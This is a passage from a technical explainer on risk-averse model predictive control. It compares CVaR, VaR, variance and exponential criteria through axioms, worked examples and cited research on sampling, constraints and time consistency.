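| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |

(Majumdar and Pavone list the variance penalty as failing all four, but it does satisfy the translation axiom, because a sure cost adds nothing to the variance.)

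Like CVaR, every coherent risk measure has a dual form in which it equals the highest expected cost over some fixed set of probability distributions. Coherent measures differ only in which set they use.

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should meet these axioms too, using the deposits that their imaginary agency requires. If the owner also has to pay a fixed fee, the deposit should rise by the amount of the fee. If the agency changes currency, the deposit should be converted at the exchange rate. The deposit for two robots should not exceed the sum of their separate deposits, since one robot may do well when the other does badly.

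VaR fails this last requirement. Suppose two robots each face plan A's costs independently and the agency sets α at 0.03. Each robot alone has a VaR of 4. But the chance that at least one incurs the large cost is 3.96%, which exceeds α, so their combined VaR is 108. The owner would deposit 8 to register the robots separately and 108 to register them as a fleet. With CVaR, the separate deposits total 141.3 and the joint deposit is 109.3.

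They add two further axioms. Law invariance requires equal deposits for equal cost distributions. Comonotone additivity requires the joint deposit for two robots to equal the sum of their separate deposits if their costs always rise and fall together, since there is then no diversification to justify a discount. A known theorem shows that the criteria satisfying all six axioms are exactly the spectral risk measures. Any criterion that passes the agency's test is therefore a weighted average of CVaRs, with expected cost and the worst case as the two extremes.

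This is a good argument for a regulator who has to set deposits, but it is less clear that it should apply to a robot's planner. Majumdar and Pavone themselves have doubts about subadditivity and comonotone additivity. They consider a humanoid robot whose cost is the sum of a penalty for leaning and a penalty for looking away from a target. The robot cannot do one of these tasks without the other, so it isn't obvious what the sum of the separate scores would mean. They leave open whether such low-level control needs different axioms.

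Subadditivity also has critics in finance, although most academics, practitioners and regulators accept it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its 2016 market risk rules. But Rau-Bredow argues in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer* (2019) that a bank merger can increase the payouts of a deposit insurance scheme and spread losses to other banks, and that a subadditive measure cannot reflect this. The argument has less force for a planner with an explicit model. If two robots can collide when they operate together, their total cost is no longer the sum of the costs they would incur alone. Once the model includes collisions, even a subadditive criterion can give the pair a higher score than the sum of their separate scores.

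Positive homogeneity seems harder to defend. Majumdar and Pavone justify it as a change of units, and switching from pounds to pence should not affect a decision. But the axiom also applies when the losses themselves grow. An owner with savings of 150 can cover plan A's large cost of 104 but not one of 208, yet a homogeneous criterion that prefers A to B must still prefer A when all the costs of both plans double. The exponential criterion can reverse the preference, since doubling every cost has the same effect on its ranking as doubling θ. At θ = 0.04, doubling plan A's costs raises its score from 10.01 to 44.4. Some theorists therefore replace subadditivity and positive homogeneity with convexity, a weaker requirement that still rewards diversification and that the exponential criterion satisfies.

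### The independence axiom

CVaR violates the independence axiom of expected utility. At α = 0.5, a sure cost of 5 scores 5 and a coin flip between 0 and 8 scores 8, so the planner prefers the sure cost. Now suppose each option has a 50% chance of being replaced by a cost of 100. The worst half of the cases then all cost 100, so both options score 100 and the planner becomes indifferent between them, even though the same change was made to both.

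The preference can also reverse. At α = 0.6, the planner prefers plan A to plan D, with scores of 7.33 and 8. If each plan has a 50% chance of being replaced by a sure cost of 200, that cost fills most of the tail, so only the worst fifth of each original plan's outcomes still counts. The scores become 169 for A and 168 for D, and the planner switches to D.

The reserve formula helps to explain the violation. For a fixed reserve s, s + max(Z − s, 0)/α is a transformed cost, and minimizing its expectation satisfies the independence axiom. But CVaR uses the best s for each distribution. In the coin example, when the cost of 100 is added, the best reserve can rise to 8 or more, so the differences between 0, 5 and 8 no longer matter. The variance penalty, which Wang and Chapman place in the same family of criteria, violates independence for the same reason.

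Suppose a robot's battery fails in 6% of trajectories whatever the robot does, and the failure always costs the same amount, which is more than any other outcome. The 5% CVaR is then identical for all plans, so minimizing it does not favor plans that avoid collisions, delays or anything else under the planner's control. Mixing in the mean would restore some sensitivity to these costs, but only on a risk-neutral basis.

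Changing the spectral weights cannot remove the violation unless it also removes the risk aversion. If adding the same sure cost to every option must not change their ranking, the axioms of expected utility allow only linear and exponential utilities. Positive homogeneity then rules out the exponential ones, so only expected cost satisfies both sets of axioms.

A designer who wants risk aversion therefore has to give up part of one set of axioms. Coherence mostly concerns adding costs together, which regulators and insurers do all the time, while independence concerns mixing probabilities, which matters more to a planner that acts in stages and learns which outcomes can still happen. Majumdar and Pavone observe that people's actual choices conflict with expected utility, partly because people avoid bets whose probabilities are unknown, but this does little to show that a robot should choose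 the same way.

### Choosing α

Unlike λ and θ, α has no units, and its meaning does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev give 10%, 5% and 1% as the usual levels in finance. In one of Wang and Chapman's examples, the planner of a stormwater system minimizes the average overflow in the worst 1% of cases, or looks for the smallest storage capacity that keeps this average below a limit. Smith and Chapman tried values of α from 0.999 to 0.005 for their thermostat. Since CVaR equals VaR plus 1/α times the expected excess over VaR, the weight on the excess ranged from about 1 to 200.

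The probability of the feared event is a better guide to choosing α than convention. If a disaster has probability p and costs more than any other outcome, its weight in the score is p/α while p is below α. Once p reaches α, the score equals the disaster's cost, and raising p further doesn't change the score. With α = 0.01, a planner would therefore give plan A the same score whether its large cost had a 2% or a 20% chance of occurring. A very small α also makes the score hard to estimate from simulations, because few trajectories fall in the tail.

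The level α also has to suit the planning horizon. On average, the worst 5% of hours occur more than once a day, while the worst 1% of years occur once a century. A value of α that is cautious for a dam may be far too lax or far too strict for a controller that plans an hour ahead.

Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the criterion by observing people's choices in the relevant setting and finding a risk measure that explains them. If CVaR is the right criterion, a single judgement is enough to fix α. The operator in the earlier example would accept a gamble between costs of 4 and 104 over a sure cost of 10 only if the chance of 104 was at most 1%. At that chance, the gamble's CVaR is 4 + 100 × 0.01/α, which equals 10 when α is 1/6. With α at the conventional 5%, the planner would accept the gamble only if the chance of 104 was at most 0.3%, less than a third of the operator's limit.

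## Computing the action from sampled trajectories

The scores in the previous sections came from known probabilities or short formulas. A controller for a robot or a chain of reservoirs usually has only a simulator, so it estimates a plan's score from the costs of simulated trajectories. With a horizon of N steps and M simulated trajectories, one pass of model predictive control runs as follows:

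1. The controller measures the state and takes the unused part of its previous action sequence as a first guess.
2. It draws M noise sequences, each with one disturbance for every step of the horizon.
3. It runs the model once with each noise sequence and adds up the costs, which gives the total costs Z₁, …, Z_M.
4. It reduces these totals to one score.
5. It changes the actions to lower the score, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the score stops improving or time runs out.
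6. It applies the first action and returns to step 1.

Many planners use the same noise sequences for every candidate, so that differences in score come from the actions and not from lucky draws. The sample versions of the criteria are:

Mean: Z̄ = (Z₁ + … + Z_M)/M

Variance: [(Z₁ − Z̄)² + … + (Z_M − Z̄)²]/(M − 1)

CVaR: min over s of { s + [max(Z₁ − s, 0) + … + max(Z_M − s, 0)]/(αM) }

The CVaR formula is the reserve formula of the previous section with a sample average in place of the expectation. It equals the average of the αM largest totals if αM is a whole number, and the largest total if αM is less than 1.

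To minimize this over the actions and the threshold s together, the planner adds one slack variable y_i for each noise sequence, which removes the kink in the max function:

minimize s + (y₁ + … + y_M)/(αM)

subject to y_i ≥ 0 and y_i ≥ Z_i − s for every i

At the solution, y_i is the amount by which Z_i exceeds s, or zero if it does not. The problem is convex if every Z_i is a convex function of the actions. For an open-loop plan, linear dynamics and convex stage costs ensure this, because the sampled noise is fixed and each predicted state is therefore a linear function of the actions. This is true even of the motor whose error grows with its force. With nonlinear dynamics the problem is usually not convex, and a solver may stop at a local minimum. The exponential criterion preserves convexity as CVaR does. The variance penalty can fail to preserve it, because a higher cost sometimes improves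 the penalized objective.

### Twenty sampled costs

The one-step problem, x₁ = x₀ + u + w with Z = u² + x₁², is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that x₀ = 10, the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and the planner's 20 draws are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and the negatives of these numbers. (Real draws would be less tidy.) With a push of −5, the cost is 50 + 10w + w², and the 20 costs in order are

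34.0, 38.0, 40.2, 41.8, 43.5, 44.4, 46.2, 47.1, 48.0, 49.0, 51.0, 52.0, 53.1, 54.2, 56.4, 57.5, 59.8, 62.2, 66.0, 74.0

At α = 0.1, the tail consists of the two largest costs, so the CVaR is (66.0 + 74.0)/2 = 70.0. In the version with slack variables, a threshold of 62.2 gives excesses of 3.8 and 11.8 for these two costs and zero for the other 18, so the score is again 62.2 + (3.8 + 11.8)/2 = 70.0.

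| | Push −5: sample | Push −5: exact | Push −6: sample | Push −6: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50.9 | 51 | 52.9 | 53 |
| Variance | 97.6 | 102 | 63.0 | 66 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 69.3 |

The harder push has the higher mean and the lower CVaR. For these draws, the push with the lowest CVaR is −5 minus half the average of the two largest draws, or −5.85. It was lucky to get this close to the exact answer, −5.88, with 20 samples. If the largest draw had been 3.0 instead of 2.0, the CVaR planner would have pushed by −6.1, while the best risk-neutral push would have moved only from −5 to −5.025.

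### Sampling error and missing events

CVaR is sensitive to single draws because only about αM of the M samples determine its value. Its standard error is approximately

(standard deviation of the excess over VaR)/(α√M)

For Gaussian costs, the standard error of the CVaR estimate is 1.9 times that of the mean at α = 0.1 and 4.6 times at α = 0.01. Matching the precision of the mean therefore takes about 3.7 and 21 times as many samples, respectively. These ratios are larger for costs with heavier tails. The CVaR estimate is also too low on average. For example, the two largest of 20 standard Gaussian draws average 1.64, while the true average of the worst tenth is 1.75.

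Rare events cause a different kind of error. Plan A costs 104 with probability 2% and 4 otherwise, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 24. With 20 samples, the planner sees one of three scores:

- 4, if no sample contains the large cost (probability 67%)
- 54, if one does (27%)
- 104, if two or more do (6%)

These estimates average 23.6, which is nearly right, but none of them is close to 24. In two cases out of three the planner treats A as a plan that always costs 4, and no choice of α or risk functional can correct this, because the sample doesn't contain the large cost. A controller that draws new noise at every step could switch back and forth between A and the safe plan B as the event appears in its sample and disappears.

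The planner must draw about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of including an event of probability p at least once. That is roughly 150 samples for plan A and 3,000 for a one-in-a-thousand event.

### Importance sampling

If the designer knows which conditions are dangerous, the planner can draw them more often and correct for it afterwards. This is called importance sampling. Each sample receives a weight equal to its true probability divided by the probability with which the planner drew it. Suppose the planner simulates plan A's large cost half the time. Large costs then have a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and small ones a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. With ten samples of each, the total weight is 20, and the worst tenth has a weight of 2. The large costs fill 0.4 of this and small costs the remaining 1.6, so the estimate is

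(0.4 × 104 + 1.6 × 4)/2 = 24

which is exact. Usually, however, the dangerous conditions depend on the plan, and the designer doesn't know them in advance.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, find the dangerous conditions automatically. They train a policy in advance from simulated episodes instead of planning online, but the estimation problem is the same. Their sampler shifts the sampling distribution towards the conditions that preceded the worst outcomes in each batch. A fifth of every batch still comes from the original distribution, in case the dangerous conditions change as the policy improves. They prove that drawing only from the worst fraction α of cases would reduce the variance of the estimated gradient to at most α times its original value, which cancels the loss from discarding the other samples. In practice the gain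 is smaller because the sampler can only approximate the tail. The method also requires some control over the conditions, such as the hour at which a test car drives or the settings of a simulator.

### Blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues describe a problem with the tail, "blindness to success", that better sampling of bad conditions does not solve. In their test maze, each step costs 1, up to 32 in total, and reaching the target earns 16. The shortest route crosses a zone where there is a 20% chance that a guard charges a fee, which averages 32. A longer route avoids the zone and has the lower CVaR at α = 0.05.

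The standard method simulates 400 episodes per update, keeps the worst 20 and adjusts the policy to reduce their cost. During training, up to half the episodes in a batch took the long route, but none of these was ever among the worst 20. In most updates, the agent spent all of the worst 20 episodes wandering without meeting the guard or reaching the target, and each episode cost exactly 32. The gradient depends on the differences between the costs in the tail and the threshold, so it was zero and the policy stopped improving. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the method is very unlikely to escape this plateau. If a quarter of episodes share the worst cost, its chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

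The remedy is to start training at α = 1 and lower it to the target level over the first 80% of the updates, while the sampler keeps supplying dangerous conditions. Both parts were necessary in the maze. Without the sampler, the policy learned to take the short route, and without the gradual change in α, training still ignored successful episodes. In a car-following game at α = 0.01, where the leading car occasionally braked hard, the combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method did worse in this game than the risk-neutral one, even when measured by CVaR.

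An online planner that follows gradients can get stuck in the same way if its worst trajectories all have the same cost. This can't happen in convex problems, because a convex function can be flat only at its minimum.

### Scenario trees

Solvers differ mainly in how they search for better actions and in whether the plan can respond to disturbances. A scenario tree branches on the possible disturbances at every step and has a separate action at each branching point, so its plan includes feedback.

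Sopasakis, Herceg and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-averse model predictive control*, use such trees for systems that switch randomly between a few modes, such as normal and faulty operation of a machine. They apply CVaR at each branching point instead of once to the total cost. By giving each branch its own auxiliary variables, they turn the nested expression into a single optimization problem, which is convex if each mode has linear dynamics, quadratic costs and simple limits on states and actions.

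The example has three modes with nonlinear dynamics, two state variables and a horizon of six steps. Each mode has only two possible successors, which can include itself, so the tree contains 64 mode sequences. With three successors it would contain 729, and this growth is the main limitation of the method. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the upper tail of the cost distribution was noticeably shorter with α = 0.5 than with α closer to 1. The fully worst-case controller (α = 0) had no feasible plan from the same starting point.

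### Random search over action sequences

Where the dynamics are complicated or the costs have jumps, many planners sample action sequences at random and move towards the better ones. *Adaptive Risk Sensitive Model Predictive Control with Stochastic Search* (Wang, So and colleagues, 2021) does this for CVaR. Its planner draws candidate sequences from a Gaussian distribution around the current plan and simulates each one many times with different noise samples. It estimates each candidate's CVaR from the resulting costs, then shifts the distribution towards those with low CVaR. The number of simulations required is the number of candidates times the number of noise samples, but the method needs no derivatives of the model.

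Wang and colleagues compared the planner at α = 0.1 with a neural-network policy trained in advance to minimize CVaR. The tasks were two standard control problems, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. The difference was small on the pendulum, where the planner's CVaR was 203.7 against the policy's 206.8 at the highest noise level. On the cart, it was 292.3 against 302.8 with little noise and 326.9 against 659.6 at the highest noise level. They attribute the planner's advantage to updating its plan online, while the trained policy stays fixed. Both methods minimized CVaR, so the results provide little evidence about whether CVaR itself was a good choice.

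*Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Yin, Zhang and Tsiotras, 2022) uses CVaR as a penalty instead. Ordinary path integral control simulates many action sequences without disturbances and averages them, giving exponentially larger weights to those with lower costs. The risk-aware version also simulates each sequence with disturbances and estimates its CVaR. If the CVaR exceeds a limit, the controller adds ten times its value to the sequence's cost, so the sequence has little influence on the average. With 1,024 sequences and 300 disturbed trajectories for each, choosing one action takes 307,200 simulations of 30 steps. A single graphics card completed this computation 44 times a second.

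On a simulated race track 0.6 m wide with ten obstacles, the controller had 80% fewer collisions than the ordinary version over 100 laps with Gaussian noise, at about the same lap time. With uniform noise or occasional sudden jolts, the reduction was at least 50%. In a test on a 1:28 scale car, with ten laps for each controller, collisions fell from 20.3 to 9.0 per lap, while the average lap time rose from 7.11 to 7.38 seconds.

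The ordinary controller ran as many simulations, but without disturbances. The experiments therefore show the combined benefit of simulating disturbances and penalizing the tail of the resulting costs. A controller that averaged those costs might have achieved part of this benefit. The controller in *DR2-MPPI*, which considers only the uncertainty about obstacles, could also sample the robot's own disturbances, but this would require more computation.

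### Gradients through the model

If the model is differentiable, the planner can draw the noise first, treat it as a fixed input, as in x′ = f(x, u, w), and calculate how each sampled total changes with each action. Patton, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributional Framework for Risk-Sensitive End-to-End Planning in Continuous MDPs*, show that the criterion then affects only the weights the planner uses to combine the gradients of Z₁, …, Z_M. The last two columns of this table give the weights for the 20 costs above.

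| Criterion | Weight on sample i | Costliest sample | Cheapest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1/M | 5% | 5% |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.025 | 1/M + 2λ(Z_i − Z̄)/(M − 1) | 11% | 0.5% |
| Exponential criterion, θ = 0.1 | proportional to exp(θZ_i/2) | 14% | 1.9% |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1/(αM) in the tail, otherwise 0 | 50% | 0% |

They tested their planner, RAPTOR, with all four criteria on three simulated problems. In the first, a vehicle had to cross a plane with a patch of very noisy ground in the middle. The risk-neutral plan went straight through the patch, and its trajectories often failed to reach the goal. All three risk-averse plans went around the patch. In a network of five reservoirs, the risk-averse plans kept the water lower to avoid floods. In a house with five heated rooms, they kept the rooms warmer than necessary so that the temperature would not fall below a limit.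 More risk aversion generally reduced the spread of the costs. Each plan took less than three minutes to compute on an ordinary PC.

The CVaR plan for the vehicle also had a better average result than the risk-neutral plan. This would be impossible if the risk-neutral plan were optimal, because it would then have the best average by definition. Patton and colleagues suspect that their rule for stopping the optimization early worked less well for the volatile risk-neutral objective. The optimizer can evidently matter as much as the criterion. In the heating problem, CVaR was harder to optimize than the other two risk-averse criteria at some settings, perhaps because it discards so many samples.

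### Why open-loop plans are too cautious

The planner of Yin and colleagues and the simpler form of RAPTOR score fixed action sequences, so their predictions leave out the corrections made by re-planning. A small example shows how much this can worsen a risk-averse planner's performance.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a gap at a cost of 10 or by a detour at a cost of 20. Hitting the side of the gap adds 100. The gap is nine steps away, each step adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to the robot's sideways position, and the robot collides if it arrives more than 6 units off centre. Steering adds no cost.

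| Prediction for the gap | Standard deviation on arrival | Collision probability | Expected cost | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 3 | 4.6% | 14.6 | 101 |
| Correction at every step | 1 | about 2 in a billion | 10 | 10 |

A risk-neutral planner chooses the gap with either prediction. A CVaR planner that scores fixed action sequences takes the detour, which adds 10 to the cost unnecessarily, because the robot would have corrected its course on the way to the gap. This overestimate of risk grows with the horizon. If the planner made the choice four steps before the gap, the predicted standard deviation would be 2 and the CVaR 15.4, so it would go through the gap.

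Patton and colleagues prove for the exponential criterion that the best fixed sequence never scores better than the best feedback policy. This is also true for the other criteria, because a fixed sequence is itself a policy that ignores its measurements. They also trained neural-network policies, which can respond to the state. These sometimes did worse than fixed sequences, because they have more parameters to train and must learn what to do across the whole state space.

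A cheaper remedy is to include a simple correction rule in the prediction and optimize only what is added to it. If the robot corrects half of its displacement at each step, the variance follows

next variance = (1 − ½)² × current variance + 1

and settles at 4/3, compared with 9 for the fixed sequence after nine steps. Even a crude rule therefore removes most of the false risk. A rule that is too weak leaves some of it, and one that is too strong may cost more effort than it saves.

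### Moving risk into a constraint

So far the planner has minimized a risk functional of the total cost. An operator may instead want to minimize expected fuel or effort and keep the risk of collision or overflow below a limit, without having to put a price on a collision. Let G be the amount by which a trajectory violates the requirement, such as the depth of an overflow, with negative values for trajectories that meet it. The two usual constraints are

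Chance constraint: P(G > 0) ≤ α

CVaR constraint: CVaR_α(G) ≤ 0

Suppose two plans each overflow a tank in 4% of cases, the first by 1 cm and the second by 100 cm, and otherwise keep the water 10 cm below the rim. With α = 0.05, both satisfy the chance constraint, which limits only how often the tank overflows. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% with an overflow and 1% without, so the CVaR of G is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 cm for the first plan and 78 cm for the second. Only the first satisfies the CVaR constraint. Since CVaR is never below VaR, any plan that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint at the same α.

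The CVaR constraint is also easier to handle with samples than a constraint on the fraction of trajectories that violate a limit. That fraction changes in jumps as the actions change, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (Lew, Bonalli and Pavone, 2023) rewrites the CVaR constraint using one threshold and M slack variables, as in the minimization problem above, which gives smooth constraints that standard solvers accept.

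G is the worst violation at any time on the trajectory. Limiting the risk separately at each time is much weaker. If each of 20 steps has an independent 5% chance of collision, the chance of at least one collision is 64%. A common fix is to divide the 5% among the steps, but this is usually too strict because it counts a trajectory that stays inside an obstacle for several steps as several collisions.

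In their main test, a simulated drone carried an unknown load past three obstacles of uncertain shape. The planner used 50 samples, and the researchers checked each plan on 10,000 new ones. They compared their planner with a chance-constrained planner that divides the permitted risk and approximates the state as Gaussian.

| α | CVaR constraint: violations | CVaR constraint: effort | Divided chance constraint: violations | Divided chance constraint: effort |
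|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 76.6 | 1.3% | 69.9 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 54.0 | 2.3% | 61.8 |
| 20% | 8.4% | 48.3 | 3.9% | 54.5 |
| 30% | 11.7% | 46.0 | 6.0% | 50.7 |

A planner that ignored uncertainty needed an effort of only 31.4 but violated the constraints in 73.8% of cases. At α = 10% and above, the CVaR constraint produced plans that needed less effort than those from the divided chance constraint, and still kept the violation rate well below α. At 5%, however, its plans needed more effort and violated the constraints more often, possibly because a tail of two and a half samples is too small to guide the plan well.

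The small sample had other effects. On the new samples, the CVaR of the violation was slightly above the limit of zero at three of the four levels, as happens when a planner fits its actions to a particular set of draws. Lew and colleagues show that replacing zero with a small negative margin restores the guarantee if M is large enough, and that the number of samples their bound requires grows with the inverse square of the margin. In a second test, with a car and a pedestrian, the effort was almost the same at α = 1% (56.3) and α = 2% (56.1). With 50 samples, these two constraints are identical because both require that no sampled trajectory comes too close to the pedestrian.

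Other planners derive CVaR constraints differently. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a chance constraint for a vehicle whose prediction errors are known only from recorded samples. Because those samples may be unrepresentative, it tightens the chance constraint into a convex one that resembles CVaR and can be solved in real time. In experiments with a 1:5 scale vehicle, the controller avoided obstacles that the same kind of controller could not avoid without this constraint.

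*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026) uses CVaR in both the objective and the safety constraint of a path integral controller. In an insertion task, the controller succeeded when the constraint covered the worst 10% of cases or fewer, but failed when it covered the worst half. A chance-constrained controller also failed, but it planned with a single estimate of the unknown parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of CVaR.

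### Guarantees for the running controller

Even if a plan satisfies a constraint, the controller may violate it after re-planning many times, or may have no feasible plan at the next step. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (Schießl, Ou et al., 2026) proves that neither failure occurs for linear systems whose noise distribution is known, even if it is not Gaussian. The objective is expected cost, and the risk functional appears only in the constraints. The functional must be monotone, depend only on the random variable's distribution, and shift by the same amount as any constant added to that variable. VaR and CVaR meet these conditions, but the variance penalty does not.

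They include a fixed correction rule in the prediction and split the state into two parts:

state = nominal state + error

The planned actions move only the nominal state. The error comes from the noise and the correction rule, so the designer can calculate its risk before the controller starts. A requirement that the risk of the state be at most 2 then becomes an ordinary limit on the nominal state:

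nominal state ≤ 2 − risk of the error

For Gaussian noise, the risk of the error is a multiple of its standard deviation. At α = 0.4, the multiple is 0 for expected value, 0.25 for VaR, 0.97 for CVaR and 1.35 for entropic value-at-risk, a stricter measure related to CVaR.

When the controller re-plans, it calculates the cost from the newly measured state but checks the constraint using the nominal state it predicted one step earlier. Noise therefore cannot push the nominal state over its limit, and the rest of the old plan, extended by one suitable final action, always remains feasible. Schießl and colleagues also show that the long-run average cost exceeds the best achievable steady value by at most a constant that depends on the correction rule and the terminal cost.

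The numerical example regulates a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage to another. The noise has a variance of 0.1 in each of two state variables, and the risk of the first variable must not exceed 2 at α = 0.4. In 15,000 simulated runs, the controller satisfied the constraint with each of the four risk functionals, and the limits became more restrictive in the same order as the multiples above. With the correction rule that is optimal for the unconstrained problem, the average cost converged to the best steady value. With a rule designed for a much higher penalty on control effort, the average cost settled at a higher value, even though the controller still optimized its plan at every step.

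The guarantee concerns risk as assessed before the controller starts. After a run of bad disturbances, the probability of exceeding the limit at the next step can be much higher than α without violating the guarantee.

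## Re-planning and time consistency

A controller can assess the same choice differently before and after a disturbance, even if its model and criterion have not changed. Schießl and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the assessment of risk before the controller starts. Most model predictive controllers instead apply their criterion again at every step to the remaining costs, so they may abandon a plan even when it allowed for everything that has happened.

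A plan is time-consistent if it is optimal at the start and the rest of it remains optimal, by the same criterion, from every state the controller may later reach. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-Consistency in the Mean-Variance Problem*, identify this property with Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis of dynamic programming. Plans that minimize expected cost are time-consistent because of the tower property of conditional expectation. "Plan" here means a feedback policy, so a controller that adjusts its action to a new measurement is still consistent if the policy already prescribed the adjustment.

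Time inconsistency is a change of plan when the end of the problem stays fixed. A moving horizon can also change a plan, because it shifts the end of the problem. In the two-step problem with cost u₀² + u₁² + x₂², the risk-neutral plan is to push by −x₀/3 and then by −x₁/2. A controller that again looks two steps ahead after the first push will choose −x₁/3 instead, because its problem now ends one step later.

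Time consistency matters for MPC because the controller carries out only the first action of each plan. It chooses that action based on a score for the whole plan, including later actions that it may not choose when it re-plans.

### The worst half before and after a coin flip

Suppose a planner minimizes CVaR at α = 0.5. A fair coin flip leads either to a good state, where the total cost is 0, or to a bad state, where the planner has already incurred a cost of 10 and must choose between a sure further cost of 4 and a second coin flip that adds either 0 or 6.

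| Choice in the bad state | Total cost | Expected total | CVaR at the start | CVaR of the remaining cost in the bad state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0 (50%), 10 (25%), 16 (25%) | 6.5 | 13 | 6 |
| Sure cost | 0 (50%), 14 (50%) | 7 | 14 | 4 |

At the start, the best plan is to gamble in the bad state. A planner that re-plans on the remaining cost when it reaches that state takes the certain cost of 4 instead. Calculated over both outcomes of the first coin flip, re-planning gives a CVaR of 14, which is worse than the original plan's, and a higher expected cost.

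The planner switches from the gamble to the sure cost because the worst half of the cases changes after the first flip. Before the flip, the worst half is the whole of the bad state. CVaR is risk-neutral within the tail, so the planner compares the average remaining costs, 3 for the gamble and 4 for the sure cost, and chooses the gamble. After the flip, the worst half of the remaining cases contains only those in which the gamble fails, which were a quarter of the original cases. Counting the 10 already lost would not prevent the switch, because it adds 10 to both options, giving 14 for the sure cost and 16 for the gamble.

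Whether a state belongs to the original tail depends on the cost accumulated before reaching it and on the costs of the other branches. If the good state had cost 20 instead of 0, it would have filled the worst half by itself, and both options in the other state would have given the same CVaR at the start. The reserve formula for CVaR shows the same shift. At the start, any reserve between 0 and 10 is best for the gamble, and every outcome in the bad state then counts in full. After the flip, the best reserve for the gamble lies between 10 and 16, measured in total cost.

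The conflict arises because CVaR violates the independence axiom. The first coin flip mixes each option with the same outcome, a cost of 0, and the planner's preference between the options depends on whether it chooses before or after the flip.

### Wasting money after good luck

Variance produces a different conflict. Suppose a fair coin flip leads to a cost of 0 or 10, and that after the lucky result the planner may waste an amount c. The expected cost is 5 + c/2 and the variance is (10 − c)²/4. With λ = 0.2, the score is

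5 + c/2 + 0.05(10 − c)²

Without waste, the score is 10. The lowest score is 8.75, at c = 5, so the best plan is to waste 5 after good luck. But once the coin has landed on the lucky side, the remaining cost has no variance. Waste would then only add to the cost, so a planner that re-plans will not waste anything.

The law of total variance, used earlier, splits the variance into the average variance left after the flip and the variance between the two results. The first part is zero however much the planner wastes, while wasting 5 reduces the second from 25 to 6.25. After the flip, the planner's calculation includes only the variance that is left, so it no longer counts any benefit from the waste. *Time-Consistent Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Discrete and Continuous Time* (2012) gives the same explanation for investors: once they know the result of a period's trading, there is no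 risk left in that period to minimize.

A limit on variance has a similar effect. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) describes a system that first incurs a cost of 0 or 10 and then normally incurs another 10. The total cost is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the planner raises the later cost to 20 when the first cost is 0, so that the total is always 20.

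### Computing mean-variance plans

Ordinary dynamic programming fails for the variance of the total cost, so a planner needs other methods to find the best mean-variance plan. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) prove in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that, even over a fixed, finite horizon, it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy achieves at least a given expected reward with at most a given variance. This means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem in general unless P = NP.

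The proof uses another coin flip. On one side, the process ends with a total of zero. On the other, it runs for n steps, and at step i the planner must add or subtract a given whole number rᵢ. The variance can be zero only if this second total is also zero, which requires splitting the numbers into two groups with equal sums. This is easy for 3, 5 and 8, but no known method is fast for every long list of large numbers. Nothing is random after the first flip, so the difficulty comes from having to match the total on a branch that did not occur.

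If the policy may depend only on the time and the physical state, the problem remains NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. If it may also depend on the total accumulated so far, and all rewards are whole numbers, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms whose running time grows with the size of the numbers, not just with how many digits they have. These algorithms rely on the identity

Var[Z] = E[Z²] − (E[Z])²

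E[Z] and E[Z²] are both linear in the frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state. For a given mean, the planner can therefore find the smallest E[Z²] by linear programming. Repeating this over a fine grid of means approximates the whole trade-off between mean and variance.

The 2025 algorithm in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* searches for the right mean instead of trying every point on a grid. Like the method for variance per step described earlier, it starts with a guess y for the mean, but here y refers to the total. In terms of cost, it runs as follows:

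1. Find the policy that minimizes E[Z + λ(Z − y)²]. Dynamic programming can do this if the planner keeps track of the accumulated cost.
2. Set y to the expected cost of that policy.
3. Repeat until the policy stops changing.

In the waste example with λ = 0.2, the first step gives c = y − 2.5 (or zero if negative) and the second gives y = 5 + c/2. If y starts at 5, the planned waste is 2.5, then 3.75, then 4.375, approaching the optimum of 5.

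The algorithm always converges, but sometimes only to a local optimum. Suppose the planner can waste either 6 or nothing. With y = 5, wasting nothing scores 5 in the lucky state and wasting 6 scores 6.2, so the algorithm stops at wasting nothing. That plan's original score is 10, while wasting 6 scores 8.8. The algorithm is certain to converge to the global optimum if the state and action sets are convex and the dynamics and rewards are linear in both states and actions. In the published tests, it found the global optimum for an investment problem from every initial guess, and also for a queueing problem, but found only local optima for an inventory problem.

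Two related problems are easier:

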